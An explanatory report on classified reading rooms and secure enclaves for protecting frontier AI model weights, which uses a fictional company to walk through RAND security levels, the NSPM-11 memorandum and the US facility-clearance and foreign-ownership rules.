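# Classified reading rooms and classified enclaves for AI model weights

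## The two designs and what they are meant to protect

Security researchers and policy analysts have proposed classified reading rooms and classified enclaves for companies building frontier models, the most capable AI models. A reading room is a small, government-approved room where a few employees with security clearances read and discuss secret intelligence about the people trying to rob or sabotage their company. An enclave is an isolated site or network, guarded to something like government standards, that holds the company's models, the computers that train them, or the research behind them. Both designs copy how the US government handles its secrets, and most of the proposals and rules so far are American.

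A reading room protects the government's information, while an enclave protects the company's property, such as its model weights, though both can have a heavy door, an access list and lockers for phones. Staff can learn about threats in a reading room, but the company's model stays just as easy to steal unless someone acts on those warnings elsewhere. A company could also build an enclave without any of its staff ever seeing classified information.

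Larkfield, a company invented for this example, has 1,500 employees, an office in San Francisco and a rented data centre in Texas. It sells access to its best model over the internet.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Larkfield's model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with roughly random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model does its job well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, or retrain it to drop its safety limits, without Larkfield's oversight.

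*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because everything expensive about a model ends up in them. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work that out from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked permanently.

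The size of model weights helps protect them, because a thief has trouble copying terabytes unnoticed. Many employees use the model, but few need to read the raw file, so the company can put the weights behind an interface that lets employees query the model without copying the weights.

Larkfield's other valuable possession is its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods it uses to clean data, arrange a training run or get better answers out of a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights" and explains why they are worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief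 trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Methods are also much harder to secure. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the best take very little information to describe. Experts at RAND's workshop said the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting the size of outgoing files would not prevent such a leak.

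### Inside each facility

Larkfield's reading room has a table, a safe, and perhaps a terminal on a classified government network. Six employees may enter: the head of security, three people who hunt for intruders on the company's systems, the manager of the data centre, and one executive senior enough to approve spending without giving a reason. A briefer joins them from the FBI or from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks. Suppose the briefer reports that a foreign intelligence service has been breaking into companies through a flaw in one make of network switch, and Larkfield has four hundred of those switches in Texas.

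No paper, notes or recordings leave the room. What the six people learn there remains classified, so they cannot tell the data-centre crew why the switches suddenly matter. The usual solution is a tear line, the part of an intelligence report that its author writes for release at a lower classification. It might contain only advice to update the switches' software by Friday, with nothing about who is attacking or how the government found out. Without a tear line, the head of security has to order work that looks odd and cannot explain why it is needed. Larkfield's weights are never brought into the room.

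The enclave is a much bigger undertaking. It holds racks of chips, the weights, and the code and notes that record the training methods, or only some of these. A company may, for example, keep its weights in the enclave and its training methods in its ordinary office. Researchers and technicians enter the enclave, possibly hundreds of them, all of whom need vetting. The model's answers and the results of experiments leave through channels too narrow and too closely watched for the weights to get out. The strictest version is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world.

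An air gap is a problem for a company that makes its money by selling its model online. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would need to be constantly available over the internet, and noted that this limits how far anyone can isolate them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt since then to write a standard for air-gapped sites. It was published by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, and is meant chiefly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to earn more from using its model in-house than from serving it to customers, so losing the connection would matter less. Larkfield has not reached that point, and would probably have to keep its newest model inside the enclave and sell an older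 one from ordinary data centres.

The task force's draft also covers more kinds of harm than RAND's two reports, which concentrate on theft. Thiergart and colleagues add tampering and disruption, so their list of things to protect includes the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the answers coming out, which an attacker could use to train an imitation.

### Classification, clearances and rooms

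The US government classifies information by the harm its release could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, gets further protection because it could reveal a human source or a method of collection. Agencies divide this information into compartments and admit people to them individually. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to a compartment.

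Before Larkfield's six can read the report on the switches, the government has to approve the people, the company and the room.

A personnel clearance is the government's finding that it may trust someone with classified information up to a stated level. To read any particular information within that level, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires it. Larkfield's head of security may hold a Top Secret clearance and read about intruders in AI data centres, but will not see a report on submarines because the job doesn't require it.

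Larkfield needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, the clearance applies to the organisation, not a building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these clearances. It closely examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and a company that has any must reduce or offset it before it can get the clearance. This is a current problem for the many AI companies that have raised money abroad.

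The room needs accreditation, a formal decision by a responsible authority that the space may hold classified information. A room accredited for sensitive compartmented information is called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. An intelligence directive, ICD 705, and its technical standards set the rules for building and approving one. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, three AI security researchers, describe a facility where visitors hand over their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, staff regularly search for hidden devices, and guards are armed. Whether Larkfield needs a SCIF depends on what the government wants to show it, since a room for ordinary Secret reports can be simpler.

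Volkov and colleagues proposed a different kind of "secure reading room", for outside auditors who inspect a company's model. They argue that auditors who can only send the model questions over the internet do shallow work, while auditors who receive a copy of the weights may leak it. One of their examples is the French company Mistral, which shared a model with a few other firms. The model leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of one of those firms. Volkov and colleagues would give auditors full access inside a SCIF and let them carry nothing out. Because outsiders come to this room to examine the company's secrets, it is closer to a small enclave that admits visitors. To avoid confusion, "reading room" from here on means only the room where company employees read government intelligence.

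The name "classified enclave" can also mislead, because what the enclave holds may not be legally classified. Thiergart and colleagues draw on ICD 705 for their wall and door requirements, but they replace "classified information" with their own category, "SL5-protected information". The company's chief security officer accredits the enclave, and a private vetting scheme replaces government clearances. Larkfield could follow the draft exactly and have a building that resembles a SCIF but where government analysts could not legally open classified documents.

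### Attackers and security levels

How strong an enclave must be depends on who might attack it. The usual yardstick comes from RAND, whose researchers developed it in 2024 from interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attack each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse both scales in their report on algorithmic secrets.

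| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely stop it |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 can likely stop most such attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop it |
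| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most such attacks |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks |

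The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. Thiergart and colleagues use the OC5 description almost word for word for their opponent, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and state infrastructure built over decades.

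RAND's researchers write that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" hold, but for SL5 they say only that someone could plausibly claim this. Their caution is justified, because their interviewees broadly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. The feasibility scores behind the levels are also rounded summaries of expert opinion. SL5 is therefore best read as a well-informed target rather than a tested guarantee.

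A room can't have a security level by itself, either. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories that run from stolen passwords and bribed employees to doctored equipment and armed break-ins, and found that strong defenses against one category do little against the others. One of the 38 uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of any machine it is plugged into. If Larkfield builds its Texas site to SCIF standards but buys its servers from a supplier that nobody has checked, its security level will still be low.

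Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways algorithmic secrets could get out. Six are new, including former employees, people reading over a shoulder on a train, and skilled questioners who draw an idea out in conversation. The authors use a separate five-level scale for these secrets and think a company might reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The top two levels would change working life considerably, requiring shielded, compartmented facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The authors doubt that companies could manage all of this without government help.

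A reading room has no place on either scale because it does not directly stop attacks. The case for having one comes mostly from the bottom two rows of the table. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defences from published incidents therefore misses the worst cases, some of which the government knows about. Outsiders cannot judge how much of this unpublished information concerns AI companies, or how much of it an engineer without a clearance could act on.

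### Both ideas in US policy

Federal policy now contains pieces of both designs, in neighbouring paragraphs of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). President Trump signed the order, which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, on 5 June 2026.

Section 4(b) is the one that resembles an enclave. It gives the White House science and budget chiefs 90 days to write a roadmap for advanced computing, working with the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of NSA. The roadmap "should include" commissioning advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements, as well as a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The stated purpose is to give national security agencies enough computing power. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum likewise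 presents the sites as places to run future AI systems at scale. These would therefore be government facilities, used for the government's own work. An agency might well run its copy of Larkfield's weights in one, but the section would not protect Larkfield's own training cluster.

That arrangement has some precedent. The Energy Department's national laboratories had the first supercomputers to host frontier models in classified settings, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

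Section 4(c) comes closer to what a company would want, and it is relevant to both designs. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA, through its AI Security Center, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, which is what a reading room is for, and help with vetting personnel and with the physical and digital security of data centres, which an enclave needs. They may also include joint research and mock attacks. Companies volunteer, and the agencies don't have to offer any of these activities. The memorandum doesn't mention a reading room or a SCIF for companies, though agencies would probably need one to share their better intelligence.

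Neither facility protects well against distillation, one of the threats that section 4(c) names. An attacker who distils a model sends it huge numbers of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the White House accused China in April of doing this to US systems on an "industrial scale". Larkfield gives customers access to its model over the internet, so an attacker could distil it by posing as one of them. An enclave would help prevent distillation only of the models that Larkfield keeps off the market.

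Section 3(b) also matters to companies weighing closer ties with the government, because it directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell, in its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year on listed grounds, which include threat-intelligence sharing. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore keep its briefings, but only at the government's discretion and for up to a year at a time.

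Some people outside government want a more direct effort to protect weights. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI centre agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national push to reach the top security level.

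The roadmap was due on 3 September 2026 and the partnerships on 3 October. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of a finished roadmap or of any company joining a section 4(c) partnership. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because neither paragraph requires publication and the president ordered a classified annex to the memorandum for the same 90-day date.

Only related developments have become public. In late August, NSA was taking a key part in a new voluntary programme for testing companies' models, though its deputy director would not name the participants, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Unlike a reading room, where companies see government intelligence, that programme has companies show their models to the government. On 4 October, a day after the second deadline, Trump announced a "Super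 Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Later that month, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on handling AI-related incidents from its "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the AI Security Center of section 4(c) under a new name. Larkfield can therefore identify the office that would run a partnership, but it has no published terms to plan around.

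## Getting a facility clearance

US rules bar a company's employees from classified information until the company has its own facility clearance. Larkfield's six readers therefore can't open a classified report until the government has approved both them and the company. This applies even if the head of security kept a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job at the FBI.

Those rules are in Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules. Part 117 covers what companies must do, and Part 2004 covers the agencies that share classified information with them. Five agencies can approve companies: the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Pentagon also handles approvals for most other agencies and gives the work to DCSA, so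 Larkfield would most likely deal with DCSA.

### Need and sponsorship

*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the central section of Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that a company need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. A company can't apply for its own clearance, so a sponsor has to vouch for that need. The sponsor can be a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance.

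Sponsorship is routine for a firm that makes radar parts. A big defence contractor wants the firm to work from a classified drawing, so it sends DCSA the paperwork. Sponsorship can start as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified information to bid.

The company must also exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Any foreign influence over it has to be weak enough, or well enough contained, to satisfy DCSA.

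### The application and the officers

DCSA (2024) set out the steps in a briefing for small businesses. After the sponsor submits its request, DCSA asks the company for information and identifies which risks need reducing. DCSA then holds an orientation meeting, the company puts any required safeguards in place, and DCSA decides whether to grant the clearance. About 80% of cases are simple. The other 20% are complex or show signs of risk, and an AI company with investors abroad should expect to be among them.

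DCSA typically expects a company to submit all the documents within 20 days of its welcome email, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide. That is a tight deadline for a company that has never listed its foreign customers, lenders and shareholders.

Larkfield also has to name three officers, all of whom need personnel clearances:

- The senior management official is the person in charge of the company, so at Larkfield this is the chief executive.
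- The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified information and deals with DCSA.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the company's efforts to spot employees who might misuse their access.

The security officer and the insider-threat official must be US citizens and employees of the company, so Larkfield can't give either job to an outside consultancy. DCSA may also require clearances for other people with influence over the company, such as the chair of the board. Some of them can go without a clearance if the company formally excludes them from classified information.

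The chief executive has much less freedom to opt out. If Larkfield appoints a new chief executive after getting its clearance, the board can exclude that person only temporarily, while the investigation runs. A founder in that job who refuses to be investigated could therefore cause the whole company to lose its clearance. The other two jobs allow no temporary exclusion, so Larkfield should have a second cleared employee ready to take over each one.

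If ordinary employees, such as intrusion hunters, need access during negotiations with the agency, Larkfield can put them forward for clearance while DCSA is still considering the company. DCSA doesn't wait for the outcome of their clearances before deciding on the company.

### Inspection afterwards

A facility clearance has no fixed expiry date, but DCSA keeps checking the companies that have one. It did more than 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. DCSA also recorded more than 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared facilities. These totals don't show how serious the problems were, but they suggest that a clearance doesn't guarantee good security.

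DCSA can revoke a company's clearance if the company can't or won't protect classified information. It can also invalidate the clearance, a milder suspension that stops the company from winning new classified contracts but may let it finish existing ones. DCSA can also end a clearance because the company no longer needs classified information, so Larkfield could lose its clearance if its briefings stopped and it had no other classified work.

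### How long it takes

There seems to be no recent official figure for how long DCSA takes to clear a company. Adamo Security's *A Guide to FCL Management* says that DCSA's handbook advertises 45 days but that the process really takes six months to a year. Adamo sells security services, so it has some reason to make the process sound hard, but its estimate fits the waiting times for personnel clearances, which the three officers need before the company can get a final clearance.

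Industry applicants waited 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 for Top Secret between October and December 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), an article on a recruitment site for people with clearances. Those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA has since switched to reporting the average for all cases, and after the April–June quarter of 2026 ClearanceJobs reported averages of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. Because the method changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase is real.

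The investigation takes less than half of the wait. A Top Secret case takes 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate, when an official reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. For a Secret case, the three stages take 21, 59 and 117 days.

Suppose Larkfield receives its welcome email on 4 January 2027 and all three officers submit their forms 20 days later. At average speed, their Secret clearances would arrive in early August, or Top Secret ones in late September. The company has to wait for the slowest of the three, so the real date would probably be later. DCSA may choose to grant an interim clearance before the investigations are finished, but Larkfield shouldn't count on one.

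### Storing secrets or reading them elsewhere

A facility clearance lets a company's staff see classified information, but the company can't keep any on its premises unless DCSA separately approves its ability to protect classified material there. The industry calls a company with this approval a "possessing" facility. According to ISI Defense's *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances*, if a facility is "non-possessing," the material stays at the customer's site or another government location, and the staff go there to use it.

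| What Larkfield wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Send six people to read reports at an agency's office | A facility clearance without storage |
| Run its own reading room with a safe or a classified terminal | A facility clearance with storage, plus accreditation of the room |
| Keep its own unclassified weights in an enclave | No facility clearance |
| Keep classified data, or a model that the government has classified, in an enclave | A facility clearance with storage at that level, plus accreditation of the site |

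The cheapest way to start is with a clearance that doesn't include storing classified material on site. Larkfield could send people to an FBI office for a year and find out whether the briefings are worth having before it builds a room. It can also set up its enclave without waiting for DCSA, as long as everything inside is unclassified.

Renting a classified workspace may become another option. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cited a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government. Congress has since created a pilot programme in which small defence contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems. The programme appears in the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee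 (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the record of a March meeting between officials and cleared companies. The minutes come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the clearance system for companies. With 1,500 employees, Larkfield may be too big for the pilot. A shared site would also give it only a place to work, so it would still need a sponsor.

### Clearing a company that only wants briefings

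Larkfield sells its model to the public. It wants classified information about foreign hackers so that it can protect itself, which is a good reason but not obviously a government purpose. No agency is buying anything classified from Larkfield, and no defence contractor needs it to see a classified drawing. The companies that most need a warning can therefore find it hardest to get a sponsor.

The most promising way round this is an agreement other than a purchase. Part 2004 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), defines "contracts or agreements" broadly enough to include memoranda of understanding, programmes and projects. If NSA signed a threat-sharing partnership with Larkfield under section 4(c) of the president's June memorandum, the agreement could probably justify sponsorship. Finding an agency willing to sponsor Larkfield would then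 be a bigger obstacle than the law.

A willing but cautious agency can ask for a limited clearance, which covers one narrow purpose and only that agency's information. The agency has to describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited, and formally accept the risk. If NSA made such a request, Larkfield could hear NSA's briefings, but the FBI would have to make its own request before sharing anything classified.

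A cleared company could also sponsor Larkfield. If a cloud provider with classified contracts hired Larkfield to adapt a model for a secret network, the provider could send DCSA the request. Larkfield would have to need the clearance for that job, and could lose it when the job ended. The clearance also wouldn't oblige any agency to share threat intelligence, since Larkfield's people would still have to show a need to know.

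#### The critical-infrastructure programme

DHS's Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program (CCIPP) seems close to what Larkfield needs. It lets DHS share classified cybersecurity information with selected employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. An executive signs a security agreement with DHS, and the company names a cleared person as its security contact. DHS takes on duties similar to those of a facility security officer (Code of Federal Regulations, *DHS CCIPP*, 2020), so the company avoids much of the administration.

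The programme is only for companies that don't need to store classified information, have no classified contracts or agreements, and have no facility clearance. Larkfield meets all three conditions today. If it signed a classified contract with the Pentagon, it would need an ordinary facility clearance instead. Because CCIPP doesn't allow storage, it can't support a reading room with its own safe.

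It's less clear whether Larkfield counts as critical infrastructure. The government recognises 16 sectors, and AI isn't one of them. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to add it, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to count eventually, perhaps within the existing information technology sector, but that agencies will fight over which of them takes charge. A DHS initiative called ANCHOR-CI, launched in July 2026, may offer a faster way, because it lets the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) add individual companies to existing sectors. Larkfield would still have to ask DHS whether being added this way would get it into CCIPP.

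#### Single briefings

An agency can also give someone access to classified information for a single occasion, often called a one-time read-in. Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information, allows temporary access for a one-time need if the person has passed the required investigation. The access covers only information related to that need and ends on a set date or after a set event. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to bank security staff and briefed them, by secure video link from its field offices, on who was attacking the banks' websites.

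For Larkfield, a read-in would suit an emergency. The briefer could tell its head of security that a particular foreign service was inside the Texas data centre, and the two could discuss what to do that night. Read-ins would be a poor way to follow the same attackers for a year, because the agency would have to decide to offer each new briefing. If the briefing is held in a government building, Larkfield needs no storage or room of its own, but attendees still need permission to hear the material.

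Larkfield should first ask for an unclassified tear line, which it can receive without a facility clearance. The tear line costs the company nothing, and the people who do the repairs can read it.

### Which AI companies have clearances

Outsiders have trouble telling which frontier AI companies hold facility clearances. A company may not use its clearance in advertising or promotion, and the government confirms a limited clearance only to the agency that requested it. But companies may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so job notices are useful evidence. An AI company that is hiring a facility security officer probably has a facility clearance or is trying to get one, though the notice may not show the clearance's level or whether it covers storing classified material. Securities filings can also help if a company warns investors that it could lose government work if it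 lost its clearance.

Government use of a company's model is weaker evidence that the company has a facility clearance. Anthropic's Claude was one of the only language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). But Claude was deployed there through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which operated the secure platforms and cloud services it ran on. Those two companies almost certainly needed facility clearances. Anthropic could have supplied the model without any of its staff seeing classified information, so the deal doesn't establish whether Anthropic had its own clearance. The same caution applies to Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also do government work.

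The dispute also shows that a clearance can be vulnerable to politics. After Anthropic asked for assurances about surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it, and Anthropic sued. In a dispute like this, a company whose only classified work came from the Pentagon could lose its reason for having a clearance, and might also lose its threat briefings.

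### A proposal to clear more AI companies

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes helping AI companies set up facility clearances through DCSA and expand them over time. It draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked better government vetting of AI staff tenth for cost-effectiveness. The help would include training courses, standard policies, and systems for processing clearances and keeping up with the rules. The paper also calls for more facility security officers and more firms that support them, since few AI companies have anyone who has done the job.

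This would make the paperwork easier, but Larkfield's biggest difficulty is finding a sponsor before the paperwork can begin. Gekker and colleagues say that cooperation should include formal sponsorship, and they name DCSA, the FBI, CISA and NSA as agencies that should take part. They don't say which of these would sponsor a company without a classified contract.

They also hope that clearances could be adapted to help companies vet the people who handle model weights. Current rules don't fit that aim well, because the government clears people who need classified information, and an engineer looking after unclassified weights may never need any. They recognise part of this problem and call for legal changes to extend the programmes to unclassified work. They also suggest a lighter alternative, in which the government would check staff for ties to foreign intelligence services without giving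 them clearances.

### Where cases get stuck

DCSA sometimes rejects a sponsor's request as incomplete or wrong. Larkfield would hear nothing if this happened, and may keep waiting for a welcome email. It should therefore ask its sponsor for the date on which DCSA accepted the request. DCSA told the March meeting that it was drafting a new handbook, partly to reduce such rejections for newcomers.

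If the welcome email has arrived and the 20 days have passed, the delay is probably within Larkfield. A likely cause is Standard Form 328, on which companies declare their foreign interests. Industry representatives at the meeting complained that its question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination. A company that sells its model worldwide could have thousands of such agreements, so Larkfield should start on the form before it has a sponsor.

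An officer's investigation may finish quickly, but the decision may then be delayed. By the end of March 2026, investigators were completing the fastest 90% of cases in an average of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, according to the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from PAC, the government council that oversees vetting reform. That speed moved the queue to the next stage, adjudication, where ISOO's minutes record a backlog of 9,000 Secret-level and 3,000 Top Secret-level cases. A long wait there is no cause for alarm, since about 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

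For sensitive compartmented information, an agency also has to nominate each reader, and industry representatives said the military departments had left problems with this step unresolved for more than a year. An Air Force pilot scheme cut processing times by 60–80%, but other services have yet to adopt it widely. A person who already has a clearance can also be delayed if the government's continuous checks raise an alert about something such as an arrest or a debt. The problem becomes apparent only when that person tries to join a new programme, and ClearanceJobs reports that companies have no reliable timetable for getting alerts resolved.

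Accrediting the room can also cause delays. One accrediting organisation has a backlog of 12 to 18 months, so Larkfield and six of its readers could be cleared long before it has a room of its own for them to read in. It should arrange to use an agency's office in the meantime.

Raising money can also delay Larkfield's clearance. Companies have 30 days to report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence, and industry representatives have asked for longer because the details take time to collect. If a funding round closes while DCSA is still reviewing Larkfield, DCSA could have to review the company's ownership again, even if the case is nearly finished.

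## Clearing a company that has foreign investors

A company with foreign shareholders can still get a facility clearance. DCSA must decide whether any foreign shareholder, lender, customer or partner has enough power over the company to get at classified information. Larkfield has raised money abroad, so this could be the hardest part of its application after finding a sponsor.

The eCFR section *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, in Part 2004, defines a company as under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. A lender that owns no shares but can replace the management after a missed payment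 may therefore worry DCSA more than a pension fund with 6% of the shares and no vote.

### What Larkfield has to disclose

Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), has nine yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" needs supporting documents.

| Subject | Larkfield must answer "yes" if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | A foreign person holds 5% or more of any class of its stock, directly or indirectly | A Gulf state's fund with 8% |
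| Holdings abroad | It owns 10% or more of a foreign business | A London subsidiary |
| Directors and managers | A foreign person sits on the board or holds a management position | A French research director |
| Power over decisions | A foreign person could choose directors or control decisions, even if they never have | An unused veto in a shareholder agreement |
| Agreements | It has any contract, side letter or arrangement with a foreign person | A reseller in Japan |
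| Debts | It has any debt or obligation to a foreign person | A loan from a Gulf bank |
| Revenue | One foreign person supplies 5% of revenue or net income, or all foreign persons together supply 15% | Subscriptions sold in Europe |
| Outside roles | A manager also works for or represents a foreign person | A director who advises a foreign ministry |
| Anything else | Some other fact suggests that a foreign person could influence it and so reach government information or harm government work | A founder's family ties to a foreign official |

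GSA's download page for the form, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), dates the current revision to February 2026. Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, explains that the revision did not change the number of questions or the percentage thresholds.

The ownership threshold applies to each class of stock, so a fund with 1% of Larkfield could cross it by holding a large part of a small class. Investors from the same country can also cross it with their combined holdings. If two funds from one Gulf state hold 3% each, Larkfield has to name both and report the 6% total.

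Many AI companies with no foreign shareholders will still exceed the threshold for total foreign revenue. The 2025 revision cut it from 30% to 15%, according to *Are We All Clear?* (2025), a podcast on clearances from the law firm Holland & Knight. Larkfield sells subscriptions worldwide and could easily earn 20% of its revenue abroad.

Industry representatives said the question about agreements takes months to answer, though its instructions reduce the work somewhat. Larkfield doesn't have to ask every customer about their nationality, but it must make reasonable efforts to know whom it does business with. If it has many foreign agreements that are unrelated to defence or nuclear work and bring in under 5% of gross income, it can report totals by country. It must still identify certain partners individually, including foreign firms that provide its IT, recruitment, legal services or technical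 know-how, and the suppliers of any foreign products it uses in government work.

The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. Jones treats that as a minimum, because a company with real foreign ownership must also attach its shareholder agreements, ownership charts and records of who holds each class of stock. DCSA can deny or revoke a clearance over a partial answer, such as one that leaves out a side letter, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

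### How DCSA weighs the answers

A "yes" starts an assessment and doesn't disqualify anyone. DCSA considers eight factors together:

- any record of espionage against American targets, whether government or commercial
- any penalties the company has received for transferring technology without permission
- how well the company has complied with US laws and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would see
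- where the foreign influence comes from and how large it is, including whether the holding is a majority or a minority
- any security agreements between the United States and the country concerned
- whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company

The rules don't assign weights to these factors, so nobody can calculate the result from a share register. An 8% stake held by a Canadian pension fund is likely to be accepted more easily than the same stake held by a state fund from a country that spies on American companies. Either stake will matter more if Larkfield wants access to compartmented intelligence than if it wants access to Secret reports.

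An applicant that DCSA finds to be under FOCI is ineligible for a clearance until effective safeguards are in place. Under Part 117 in the eCFR, a company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while negotiating safeguards in good faith, provided classified information doesn't seem to be at risk. DCSA may still suspend the clearance, and will do so if the company won't agree to safeguards. If the foreign influence is too great for any safeguard, DCSA refuses or revokes the clearance.

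Larkfield would therefore do better to get its clearance before a big foreign investment than after. A cleared company still has to tell DCSA when it begins negotiating a foreign merger, acquisition or takeover, and send a plan for dealing with the new owner's influence.

### The five remedies for foreign ownership

| Remedy | When DCSA may accept it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner keeps | Limits on the company's access |
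|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't elect a director and has no right to a seat | The existing directors | Its shares and ordinary votes | None |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to board representation but doesn't control the company | The owner's representative and at least one cleared outside director | Its seat and its say in ordinary business | None |
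| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Outside directors and the owner's representatives, who can't be a majority | Its representation and a direct voice in running the business | The most sensitive categories need a further government decision |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Proxy holders, who vote the owner's shares | Legal title, profits and perhaps a veto over a few major decisions | None |
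| Voting trust | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Trustees, who hold and vote the owner's shares | Profits and perhaps the same veto | None |

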